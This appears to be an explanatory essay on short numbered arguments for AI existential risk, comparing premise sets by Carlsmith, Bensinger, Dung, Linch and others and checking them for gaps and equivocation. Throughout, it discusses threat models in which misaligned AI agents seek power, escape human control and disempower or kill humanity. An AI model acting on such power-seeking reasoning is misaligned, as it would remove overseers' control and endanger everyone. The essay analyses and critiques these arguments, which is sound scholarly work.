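# Short arguments and premise lists as ways of explaining AI risk to the public

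## What a short argument for AI risk is and where the format comes from

A short argument for AI risk uses a few premises to conclude that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe, and takes a minute or two to read. Philosophers, safety researchers and campaigners write such arguments for people new to the subject, and often attach longer material for readers who want more support. Numbering the premises is a practice from analytic philosophy, where it lets opponents identify which premise they reject.

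Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, offers a complete example. In paraphrase it runs:

1. The biggest technology companies are building AI that will outdo humans at nearly every task of economic or military importance.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world and do more than match patterns.
3. Nobody can specify what such systems will want or verify what they will do, as programmers can with ordinary software. Developers can only grow them, shape them and hope that the shaping lasts.
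4. This could end very badly.

### Premises, conclusions and gaps

Lines 1 to 3 are premises, which are claims offered as reasons to believe the conclusion in line 4. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument can still be a bad one, because validity concerns only the step from premises to conclusion.

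Linch's four-line argument is not valid as it stands. A reader can accept lines 1 to 3 and see no danger, perhaps because they expect the shaping to work well enough, or because they see no reason why a capable machine with odd goals would trouble anyone. The conclusion depends on an unstated premise that connects strange goals with harm. Linch states it near the end of the essay, writing that minds better than humans at getting what they want, and with sufficiently different wants, will reshape the world for their own purposes. Someone who reads only the opening will miss this. The word "could" in line 4 makes the conclusion modest and easy to defend, but leaves open how likely the bad ending is.

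*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses a valid argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who accepts both premises must accept that AI systems will destroy humanity. But the second premise asserts most of what Linch takes an essay to defend, and a reader who doubts the conclusion will simply doubt that premise. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to classify the ways in which either premise could fail.

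### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at almost every task that matters. Line 1 of Linch's argument describes it without using the word. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts in pursuit of goals. In Linch's example, one AI gives superhumanly good advice on running a factory, while an agent runs it, including logistics and hiring.

Misaligned AI has goals or behaviour that its developers or users did not intend. A writer has to state the degree of misalignment, because a chatbot that flatters its users is somewhat misaligned but doesn't threaten anyone's survival. Linch's essay shifts between three degrees. The discussion of line 3 ends with AI goals "at least somewhat different" from human ones, the connecting claim near the end requires goals that are "different enough", and a few paragraphs later "slightly different" is enough. The evidence for a slight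 difference is much better than the evidence for a difference large enough to be fatal.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing one. People define both terms differently. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population falls drastically; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and loss of control, in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They count the first three as failures to survive, and they look ahead a few thousand years. They note that doom is less probable under a stricter definition. If one person gives a p(doom) of 10 per cent and another gives 30 per cent, they may therefore differ only in the definition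 or time frame they use.

### Three formats, and two things that resemble them

Writers also use two longer formats. One is the premise list, which breaks the case into a longer series of narrower, numbered claims, often with a probability for each. The best-known is Joe Carlsmith's 2022 list about power-seeking AI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets its own claims beside Carlsmith's premises in a table. Carlsmith's premises run from whether it will be feasible to build the relevant systems by 2070, through whether misaligned systems will seek power, to whether humanity will lose its power permanently. A separate line then states that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Short arguments nearly always omit this value judgement, which some readers will want to discuss.

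An explainer is an essay or a set of questions and answers that supports the premises for newcomers. Nielsen (2023) wrote one in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* as an imagined interview, distilled from conversations with many people, after struggling with a conventional essay. The formats often appear on the same page. Linch's four lines are followed by an explainer that takes them one at a time, and in *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, a forum version of the same piece, Linch concedes that it is longer and more detailed than a "simplest case" perhaps should be. Short arguments often grow this way once an author starts to defend the premises, and the author then has to decide whether most readers will see the short version or the long one.

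People often mistake a bare claim for a short argument. The most famous example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. Its full text is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the day of its release, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement contains no reasons, so readers learn that the signatories are worried, or say they are, but not why.

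The omission was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies. He was blunter with *Fortune*, saying that with a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, told Sullivan in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that he signed because the sentence sounds true both to those who think the problem is more or less under control and to those who expect AI to kill everyone by default. The statement worked by leaving out the points on which its signatories would disagree, which a short argument has to state as numbered premises. The statement has some weight as testimony, but Meyer suspected that the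 lack of detail also appealed to the company heads because it committed them to nothing.

A story shows one way events could go. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public remarks about AI risk into chains of premises. Four speakers shared a chain in which AI systems gain autonomy or escape human control, turn hostile in the manner of *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, and destroy humanity. This is a story laid out as an argument. Its steps only follow one another in time, and the escape gives no reason to expect the hostility. A story does explain how the harm could happen, which numbered premises tend not to do, and it may well move readers more. But a reader who finds it far-fetched may think they have answered the whole case. Linch, who imagines an AI cooling the entire planet because data centres would run better that way, tells readers that they can reject such scenarios and still worry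 because of lines 1 to 3.

### From Good's machine to Chalmers's question

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued in a few sentences of prose that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. The conclusion is that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. The argument is valid, but it doesn't address whether superintelligence would do any harm. Most later short arguments are attempts to add that step.

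Chalmers also said that he numbered the premises of his speculative thesis to show what its opponents have to deny, so that one can then ask what that denial would commit them to. In a critique on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had presented the numbered argument in a talk while refusing to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 paper does define them, so the complaint does not apply to the written version, but it is still a fair warning that numbering sentences does not make them clear.

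For the next decade or so, writers made the case mostly outside academic journals. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2021 essay by Alex Flint as typical of this informal literature. Flint's four premises concern the arrival of highly capable AI this century, the danger of rapid shifts in power, the effect of profit-driven, uncoordinated deployment, and the duty to be cautious.

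In the spring of 2023, Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human abilities) would bring ruin, "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". A long exchange with Yudkowsky followed. In *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Jonathan Erhardt (2023) thought that the two had partly talked past each other. In Erhardt's view, Chalmers could find "no clear central chain of reasoning" and kept asking how the considerations fitted together, but got further lists of considerations in reply. Erhardt tried to set out such a chain in sixteen numbered lines, and acknowledged that not all of the steps were deductively valid.

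Rob Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) gave five premises and a conclusion, but warned that nobody's actual reasons look like that. Bensinger, then at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that people who expect ruin have made "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", which means that the evidence changed how likely they think ruin is. Bensinger added that the lines of evidence that weighed most differ from person to person and are hard to recover. The "pseudo-deductive" version was meant only to organise discussion, so that people could say which premise they wanted to examine.

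This warning affects how readers should treat a short argument. A deductive argument no longer supports its conclusion if one premise is false, whereas a person whose view rests on many pieces of evidence becomes only a little less confident when one proves worthless. A critic who refutes premise 2 may therefore think the matter is settled, while the author, whose confidence never depended on that premise alone, barely changes their estimate. Each will find the other unreasonable. Bensinger's caveat can also serve as an excuse, since a case that no refuted premise could damage would be a poor one. An author who makes the caveat should be able to say which findings would lower their estimate, and by roughly how much.

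Academic philosophers still wanted the argument set out explicitly. Leonard Dung, who published an explicit version in 2024, complained that few works laid out the case at all and that most of the discussion was in blog posts, forums and think-tank reports. As a result, the arguments were less rigorous than critical readers required, and critics had no clear argument to answer and little professional reason to write careful replies to blog posts. This is less true now. The journal *Philosophy of AI* has published the two-premise argument and objections from other philosophers, and Cappelen and colleagues have answered them there. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise examines the sceptics' favourite arguments premise by premise.

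### What the numbers can hide

The case for the format is that it is brief and gives readers who disagree a specific claim to dispute. Erhardt adds that it helps the writer, who has to work out how the ideas fit together. Experiments are needed to show whether short arguments also change readers' minds.

The corresponding danger is false crispness, where a vague claim looks exact because it is numbered and listed with others. Three of Bensinger's premises begin "As a strong default". An obvious objection is that three strong defaults may not add up to a conclusion that is "very likely". *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* considers replying by switching to an openly probabilistic argument, or by stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough for the conclusion to follow. The stipulation repairs the logic, but a reader who accepted the three premises under the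 ordinary meaning of the words would have to judge them again under the new one.

The central term of the same argument was also unclear. The argument concerns AI capable of "par-human" reasoning in the hard sciences, and a commenter asked whether "human" meant the median person, someone at the 99.999th percentile, or humanity as a whole. Bensinger was not sure, and suggested the top 5 per cent of Americans with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. AI systems meeting these standards would be very different and might arrive years apart, but the numbered premise did not make clear that there was a choice between them.

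An argument can use vague words if the author defines them before the reader has to judge them. Chalmers qualified each premise of a fuller version of the argument with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other such systems, and gave nuclear war and deliberate prevention as examples. He also explained that a defeater can't be just anything that would prevent superintelligence, because the conclusion would then mean only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. He defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. These explanations take several paragraphs, which is too long for a writer who has one minute of a stranger's attention.

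Much of the work on a short argument therefore happens before anyone reads it. The writer chooses the premises and checks that the conclusion follows from them. It makes sense to assign probabilities only after that, since a probability is of little use while the wording of its premise may still change. The writer then produces an explainer that gives the support the short version leaves out, and tests the argument on readers to measure whether it has any effect and to find the premise at which they stop agreeing. The results may show that a story, or an account of something an AI system has already done, would work better.

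## Choosing the premises

Published short arguments for AI risk have between two and six premises. They mostly describe the same events, in which people build very capable AI, it pursues goals that people would not want it to have, and people lose control of the future. But authors divide these events into premises differently, and the division determines which claims a reader can see and dispute. Anyone who wants to reuse one of these arguments first needs to know which claims each premise combines.

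### The published premise sets

Cappelen and colleagues need only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" here means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, so the first premise already includes part of the danger.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might affect the world, has a three-premise argument about "competent non-aligned agents". Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give roughly this version:

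1. Humans will build AI agents, which pursue goals on their own.
2. Humans won't work out how to give these agents goals that are compatible with human welfare and values.
3. Developers or selection will make the agents highly competent, so they will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. So AIs will mostly control the future, and will steer it against long-run human welfare or values.

A fuller version on the AI Impacts wiki, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, adds two assumptions to the short list. One is that humanity will eventually develop AI at least as capable as any human at nearly every task. The other, labelled "Inaction", is that nobody will take further special action against the risk.

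The argument in a blog post shared on the Effective Altruism Forum has four steps: we will build superintelligent AI; it will be agent-like, pursuing long-term goals; we won't be able to align it, meaning give it the goals we want; and an unaligned agent of this kind will kill everyone or do something about as bad. Linch's argument has three premises: companies are building superhuman AI, much of it will pursue goals, and nobody can specify or verify those goals.

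Leonard Dung announces four substantive premises and then numbers five:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI, someone will build it by then.
3. If someone builds it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If AI with this capability tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

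Premise 5 is true by definition. Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried, so the disputable part of premise 5 is already in premise 1.

Bensinger's five premises in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concern AGI that can reason about the hard sciences about as well as people can:

1. AGIs that understand their situation, and don't value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill everyone if they can.
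2. AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will scale early AGIs up until they understand their situation and could kill everyone if they wanted to.
4. If there will very likely be no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination before AGI arrives, then, given 1 to 3, early AGI will very likely kill everyone.
5. There will very likely be no such breakthrough in time.

The first three are "strong defaults" that Bensinger expects to hold unless a breakthrough intervenes.

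The longest list comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that its author updated in 2022. The premises concern what will happen by 2070, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.
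2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do a great deal of harm, for example more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
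6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes this argument but first gives each premise a short name: Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. This practice is worth copying because people in a discussion will remember "Incentives" better than "premise 2".

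### Six claims in seven versions

All seven arguments need some form of six claims to conclude that AI agents will cause an existential catastrophe: (1) people will build AI with the necessary capabilities; (2) it will pursue goals; (3) those goals will conflict with people's; (4) it will be powerful enough to prevail; (5) nobody will stop it, either by banning it beforehand or by correcting the problem afterwards; and (6) the outcome will be catastrophic.

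In the table, a claim is "stated" if a premise is mainly about it. It is "merged" if a premise combines it with another claim or takes it for granted. It is "left out" if a reader could accept every premise, deny the claim, and so avoid the conclusion that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The numbers refer to the premises.

| Claim | Cappelen and colleagues | Grace and Young | Forum post | Linch | Dung | Bensinger | Carlsmith |
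|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Stated (1) | Merged (3) | Stated (1) | Stated (1) | Stated (1, 2) | Merged (3) | Merged (1) |
| Agency | Merged (2) | Stated (1) | Stated (2) | Stated (2) | Merged (4) | Merged (1) | Merged (1) |
| Bad goals | Merged (2) | Stated (2) | Stated (3) | Left out | Stated (3) | Stated (2) | Stated (3, 4) |
| Power to prevail | Merged (1, 2) | Merged (3) | Merged (4) | Left out | Merged (1), repeated (5) | Merged (3) | Merged (5) |
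| Nobody stops it | Merged (1, 2) | Merged (3) | Merged (1, 4) | Left out | Merged (1, 2) | Stated (5) | Merged (5) |
| Catastrophe | Merged (2) | Left out | Merged (4) | Left out | Left out | Merged (4) | Stated (6) |

Linch's lines leave out the most, which is also why they are so easy to accept.

Only Bensinger makes "nobody stops it" a separate premise (premise 5), and it is stronger than the argument needs. It rules out any breakthrough, but Bensinger admits that a breakthrough could happen and still not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Bensinger keeps the strong form because it seems true and makes the outcome look more overdetermined. This seems a poor choice for a public argument, because one impressive alignment result would refute the premise, and critics would say so, even if the result did little to reduce the danger.

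AI Impacts instead assumes inaction without predicting it, because the argument is meant to help people decide whether to act. The conclusion is therefore a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. Readers who expect governments to step in can accept this warning, and may even take it as a reason for governments to do so, but they would have to reject an unconditional prediction of doom.

Some people reject the catastrophe premise, though it can seem like a formality. Carlsmith mentions people who expect all sufficiently intelligent minds to arrive at similar and perhaps correct objectives, and others who hope that the AI systems that replaced us would be conscious and happy. Carlsmith also allows that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, if people choose it. Bensinger avoids the debate by writing about human survival, because ordinary people don't need philosophy to see why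 it would be bad for AI to kill them and their families.

The "bad goals" row doesn't show a gap that is more serious than any of the blanks. A misaligned AI need not have any reason to overthrow us. Most authors rely on instrumental convergence to get from different goals to danger. This is the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as power and self-preservation. Dung's premise 4 and Bensinger's premise 1 state this step explicitly. Grace and Young's list leaves it out, and so do the forum post's four steps, though the post explains it further down.

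Thorstad argues that the usual statement of instrumental convergence is too weak to support the argument for AI risk. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument needs the stronger claim that many AI agents would seek power to a degree that would disempower humanity if they succeeded. Bensinger, an advocate of the argument, sets nearly the same requirement, writing that ordinary instrumental convergence isn't sufficient and that the argument requires a "catastrophic" form of it. Since a critic and an advocate agree on what the premise has to contain, a writer should state it explicitly rather than rely on the word "misaligned" to imply it.

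The capability threshold also varies between arguments. Linch and the forum post require AI that beats humans at nearly everything. Carlsmith requires superiority only at some tasks that bring power, and Dung argues that AI could disempower humanity without being superintelligent. A lower threshold makes the capability premise easier to defend but makes it harder to show that the AI would prevail. A definition can also include a claim that another argument states separately. Carlsmith includes planning and strategic awareness in the meaning of "system" in premise 1, whereas *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* has a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

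### Unpacking a one-sentence case

A writer with room for only one sentence might say, "We are building minds smarter than us that we cannot yet control." This is easy to remember. It makes two claims, that people are building such minds and that nobody can control them yet, but listeners have to supply the conclusion and most of the reasons for it themselves.

*Why They Disagree* offers a way to find missing premises, which people can then argue about. It reconstructs public remarks and labels every premise as explicit or implicit. For instance, the investor Marc Andreessen says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. This counts against AI risk only if the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim, a premise the paper adds and marks as implicit.

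A writer can do the same for the one-sentence case by imagining people who accept both of its claims but are not worried. Each person's reason for not worrying points to an unstated premise. One may think of superhuman AI as a system that answers questions and has no goals. The word "minds" hints that this is wrong but gives no reason. Another will notice the word "yet" and expect people to learn how to control such minds before building them. A third will point out that people don't control their neighbours either, and that most neighbours are harmless. Others will doubt that being smarter is enough to win, or will expect the authorities to switch the AI off at the first sign of trouble.

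With those premises written in, the sentence becomes this argument:

1. Developers will build AI that outperforms humans at almost every task that matters.
2. If they build it, some of it will consist of agents that pursue goals of their own.
3. If such agents exist, people will not have learned in time to make all of their goals safe, and some agents will try to take permanent control from humanity.
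4. If some agents try this, they will succeed unless people stop them.
5. People will not stop them.
6. If AI agents take permanent control from humanity, that will be an existential catastrophe.
7. Therefore AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

This version is valid but far longer than the original sentence, which contained only the first of these six premises and about half of the third. The conclusion is also stronger than many people who use the sentence would accept, since they probably mean only that there is a serious chance of disaster. With the argument written out, they can see which lines they would want to weaken.

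After choosing the premises, a writer can put them into a better one-sentence argument, such as: "Companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at almost everything and acts on goals of its own, nobody knows how to make those goals safe, and if they turn out wrong we may not be able to take back control." This is nearly four times as long as the original sentence and less quotable, but a listener who disagrees can identify which claim they reject.

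### What happens to the claims in a shorter version

Carlsmith makes the case at three lengths in his report. Before the six premises, he gives a two-line "backdrop": intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for changing the world, and building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". In an appendix, he reduces the six premises to three: it will be possible and affordable to build the systems; it will be much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that look attractive; and the unsafe ones that people deploy will disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe.

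The last of these covers the original premises 4, 5 and 6. The short version has no separate premise about incentives, so the alignment premise now includes the doubt about them. Carlsmith gave that premise a lower probability than in the original, because an unsafe system is less likely to look worth deploying if there are no strong incentives.

Cappelen and colleagues go furthest in this direction. Their second premise, a conditional, contains nearly every disputed claim except the arrival of very powerful AI. A reader who doubts that AI will have dangerous goals and a reader who expects people to shut down dangerous systems will both reject this premise, and neither can tell from the wording that their objections differ. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true together. In the discussion under the forum post *Draft report on existential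 risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith made the same point to a commenter who had the opposite worry, that a long list makes a conclusion look too unlikely.

The large conditional has an advantage, though, because a detailed list describes one route to disaster and disaster could come by another. Carlsmith gives examples that the six premises don't cover: someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so, or deploy one by accident. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave open whether destruction would come through weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment, so their second premise covers all of these. The drawback is that the author has to defend a very broad claim, usually to readers who want to hear about a particular mechanism.

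### Arguments that don't depend on AI agents with bad goals

Some readers will never accept the premises about agency and goals, or will spend so long on them that they read nothing else. A writer can offer these readers other arguments. Grace and Young list ten in total, and warn that many of them describe the same scenarios in different terms or draw on the same evidence. A writer who presents several should therefore not count them as independent.

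Grace and Young's version of the second-species argument has three premises: humans dominate other species mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities; another "species" with abilities superior to ours would come to dominate us in the same way; and AI will in effect be such a species. The conclusion is that AI will dominate humans. Readers can follow this without a theory of machine motives, and can picture the result by thinking of a chimpanzee in a zoo.

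But the analogy is easy to attack. Carlsmith calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them, and a single uneducated human without tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Grace and Young add that elephants haven't conquered beetles, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent of far more powerful ones. Carlsmith's most serious objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. The argument also supports only a conclusion about dominance. A species that dominated us but cared about us a great deal might treat us well, so a writer who wants to argue for catastrophe has to reintroduce a claim about goals.

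*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* assumes much less. Its first premise is that AI is likely to change every aspect of life on the planet astonishingly fast, and by more than everything since our species began. The second is that such change is hard to steer, especially when it involves new technology and many powerful parties with different interests. The conclusion is only that the change could be badly out of line with human flourishing. The author thinks that arguments about extinction often assume too much and that talk of precise p(doom) figures is mostly a distraction.

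This approach works whether the trouble comes from rogue AI, rival governments or something nobody has thought of, and a reader can accept it without any opinion about what AI systems want. But it doesn't indicate how likely or how bad the outcome is, so the advice that follows from it is general: competent governments, a deep understanding of the technology, peace and the rule of law. The first premise is also a strong claim, and a sceptic who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity will reject it immediately. Grace and Young raise a related worry that AI may also help people make decisions faster, so the pace at which humans can take part isn't fixed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* summarises a similar four-premise argument by Alex Flint that rests instead on the danger of rapid shifts in power, for which history offers more evidence.

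The remaining arguments concern people and institutions that use AI badly. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not any system goes rogue. Knowledge deep enough to be very useful is also dangerous. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. There may be a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's term for a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. Superintelligent AI could find such a recipe much sooner than people would have, and make it available to far more of them. Safeguards on one AI system would not help much, because somebody else would build a system without them.

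Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will deal with problems as they appear, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. But this works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and experts are often surprised. For example, Admiral William Leahy, an authority on explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen thinks that many people find rogue AI implausible and have mistakenly dismissed the whole risk as a result. For them this argument is the obvious choice, since they already know about terrorists, arms races and slow governments. It would also hold even if the alignment problem were completely solved. But it is less distinctively about AI. Nielsen imagines a sceptic objecting that the real worry is scientific ingenuity used for destruction, and agrees. The argument also depends on a recipe for ruin existing,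 and nobody knows whether one does. It often supports a conclusion about mass death more directly than one about extinction. It may also lead readers to favour different policies. Nielsen argues that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities, a conclusion that few people who make the standard argument would want their readers to reach.

The shortest of these arguments is a single conditional in Reardon's *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*: if you think that nuclear weapons, bioweapons or climate change are existential risks, you should think the same of advanced AI, because these are all products of intelligence and AI will give us more intelligence, faster. In the comments on *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, Linch granted that this case is simpler in an important sense, and invited someone to rewrite it without jargon and tacit assumptions. A rewrite might go like this.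 Human ingenuity has already produced weapons that could kill a large part of humanity. AI will help people to invent more such weapons, sooner. Defences may not improve as quickly. So AI could lead to a catastrophe of our own making. The weak point in this version is the premise about defences. Reardon concedes that AI might favour defence over attack, and rests the case on the claim that we can't count on it.

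Grace and Young also describe a scenario in which AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people hand most decisions over to it, and they lose control without any weapons or hostile machines. They end up like a child monarch, who holds power officially but can't use it well. Many readers will recognise the first steps from their own work. The step from relying on AI to losing power is the difficult one, because people already rely on software that far outperforms them and haven't obviously lost power to it.

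### Two, four or six premises

A claim deserves to be a separate premise if the intended readers are likely to dispute it, but it can be combined with others if they will accept it immediately. The right number of premises therefore depends on who the readers are and what the writer wants from them.

A two-premise argument suits a seminar or a debate, where the other side can answer. Cappelen and colleagues chose their format partly to shift the burden of proof, so that sceptics have to explain how humanity will survive and can't simply dismiss accounts of its destruction as speculative. This works on people who already know the subject. A newcomer who reads that powerful AI will destroy humanity sees an unsupported claim and has no reason to accept the burden of proof.

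For the general public, four premises are probably about right. They leave room for the steps that newcomers don't supply for themselves, and still take under a minute to read. None of the published sets is ideal for this purpose, but a writer could combine them:

1. Companies are likely to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything that matters.
2. Much of this AI will pursue goals with little supervision.
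3. Nobody knows how to make sure that those goals are safe, and an AI with the wrong goals could have reason to take control from people.
4. By then, people may not be able to stop it.

The argument can conclude that AI could kill everyone, if that is what the author expects. Bensinger warns that more abstract wording misleads people about how severe the danger is, because they assume that anyone who feared something so terrible would say it outright. An author who mainly fears a permanent loss of control should say that, and will need another line to explain why it would be so bad.

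A list of six premises helps critics, analysts and policy staff, who need to know exactly which claim they doubt or which one a proposed law would affect. Thorstad could set aside feasibility and the value of humanity's future and challenge two named premises, which would have been much harder with a two-premise argument. But a list this long is slow to read. Carlsmith's original third premise has 55 words, and the 2025 wording that Thorstad uses still has 33. The detail also makes the case look like a prediction of one particular future, and Carlsmith admits that it feels that way to him too.

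A writer can publish both a four-line argument for everyone and a longer list of six or more premises for readers who want to argue. Both versions should present the claims in the same order and under the same names, so that a reader who objects to the third line can easily find the premises behind it.

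## Checking that the conclusion follows

An argument can state every claim it needs and still fail because a word changes meaning between steps, which philosophers call equivocation. This is easy to miss in arguments about AI because the most important words ("misaligned", "powerful", "control", "agent") all come in degrees. A reader who accepts a premise because the weak meaning makes it plausible, and doesn't notice that the next step needs the strong meaning, will think the argument is better than it is.

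To check a draft, a writer can define each key word, put the definition in place of the word wherever it appears, and see whether every premise still looks true. The writer can then work out how strong each premise has to be for the next step of the argument to follow, and compare that with what the evidence supports. The last check is to look for a case, real or imagined, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One such case shows that the argument isn't valid as worded.

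Small words need checking too. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* has three premises, roughly as follows:

1. If people develop superhuman AI, at least some of the systems will probably be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, they will very probably bring about a bad future.

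Premises 1 and 2 show at most that some systems will have bad goals, but premise 3 is about most of them. Imagine a thousand superhuman systems, of which ten have terrible goals and the other 990 are tools that people use to contain the ten. All three premises hold in this world, yet it may turn out well. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines an earlier version of the argument, which starts by claiming that "any given system" is likely to be goal-directed. This claim closes the gap but is harder to defend. A writer could also keep "some" and argue that a few bad systems would be enough to make the outcome bad.

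### Thorstad's ladder

Thorstad applies the same kind of check to instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking both depend. The standard statement comes from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that some things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the two halves of this statement and adds a stronger claim:

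- Goal Realization: there are things that would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, in an existential catastrophe.

Goal Realization is a claim about what would be useful, whereas Goal Pursuit is about what agents will do. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, for example, even though he has many uses for the money, because an agent with several goals doesn't take every opportunity to advance one of them.

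Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about degree. Thorstad pursues money, for example by hoping to receive a salary every month, but far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others. Hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity, partly because they would fail, but also because most people find ruling the world unappealing. A person can therefore clearly fit Goal Pursuit without fitting Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

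Thorstad finds that many academic statements of instrumental convergence amount to Goal Realization alone. The same happens in popular writing. "Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power" is true, and readers accept it immediately, but it doesn't show whether an AI would harm anyone to get that power.

### How misaligned is "misaligned"?

Writers often try to reach the catastrophic claim by way of misalignment. Thorstad sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

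1. Humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents.
2. Misaligned agents would be likely to pursue some things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.
3. So a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to do this.

By the usual definition, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned. That definition makes premise 1 very likely true, since nobody expects developers to get every goal exactly right. But it also makes premise 2 false, or at least unsupported, because such a tiny error in a system's goals wouldn't give it a reason to overthrow anyone.

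Thorstad offers two stronger definitions that would make premise 2 plausible. Under "catastrophic underweighting", an agent counts the disempowerment of humanity as much less bad than it should. Under "rapid swamping", an agent values something so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. But either definition makes premise 1 doubtful. Anyone defending it would have to show that developers will deploy agents with values this distorted, and examples of slightly wrong goals don't show that.

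### Two replies

Bensinger can answer the bank robbery example because the first premise of *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* covers only AGIs that don't value human survival for its own sake. A person who spares the bank out of concern for others is therefore not a counterexample. Bensinger thinks little more is needed to reach catastrophe when an agent lacks that concern. People might interfere with its plans, and it could put the resources they use and the matter they are made of to other purposes. With most goals, such an agent would therefore have reason to kill everyone if it had an easy and reliable enough way to do so. Bensinger also cites an earlier paper for the point that agents of similar ability have reason to compromise and trade, while one with a large advantage can take what it wants.

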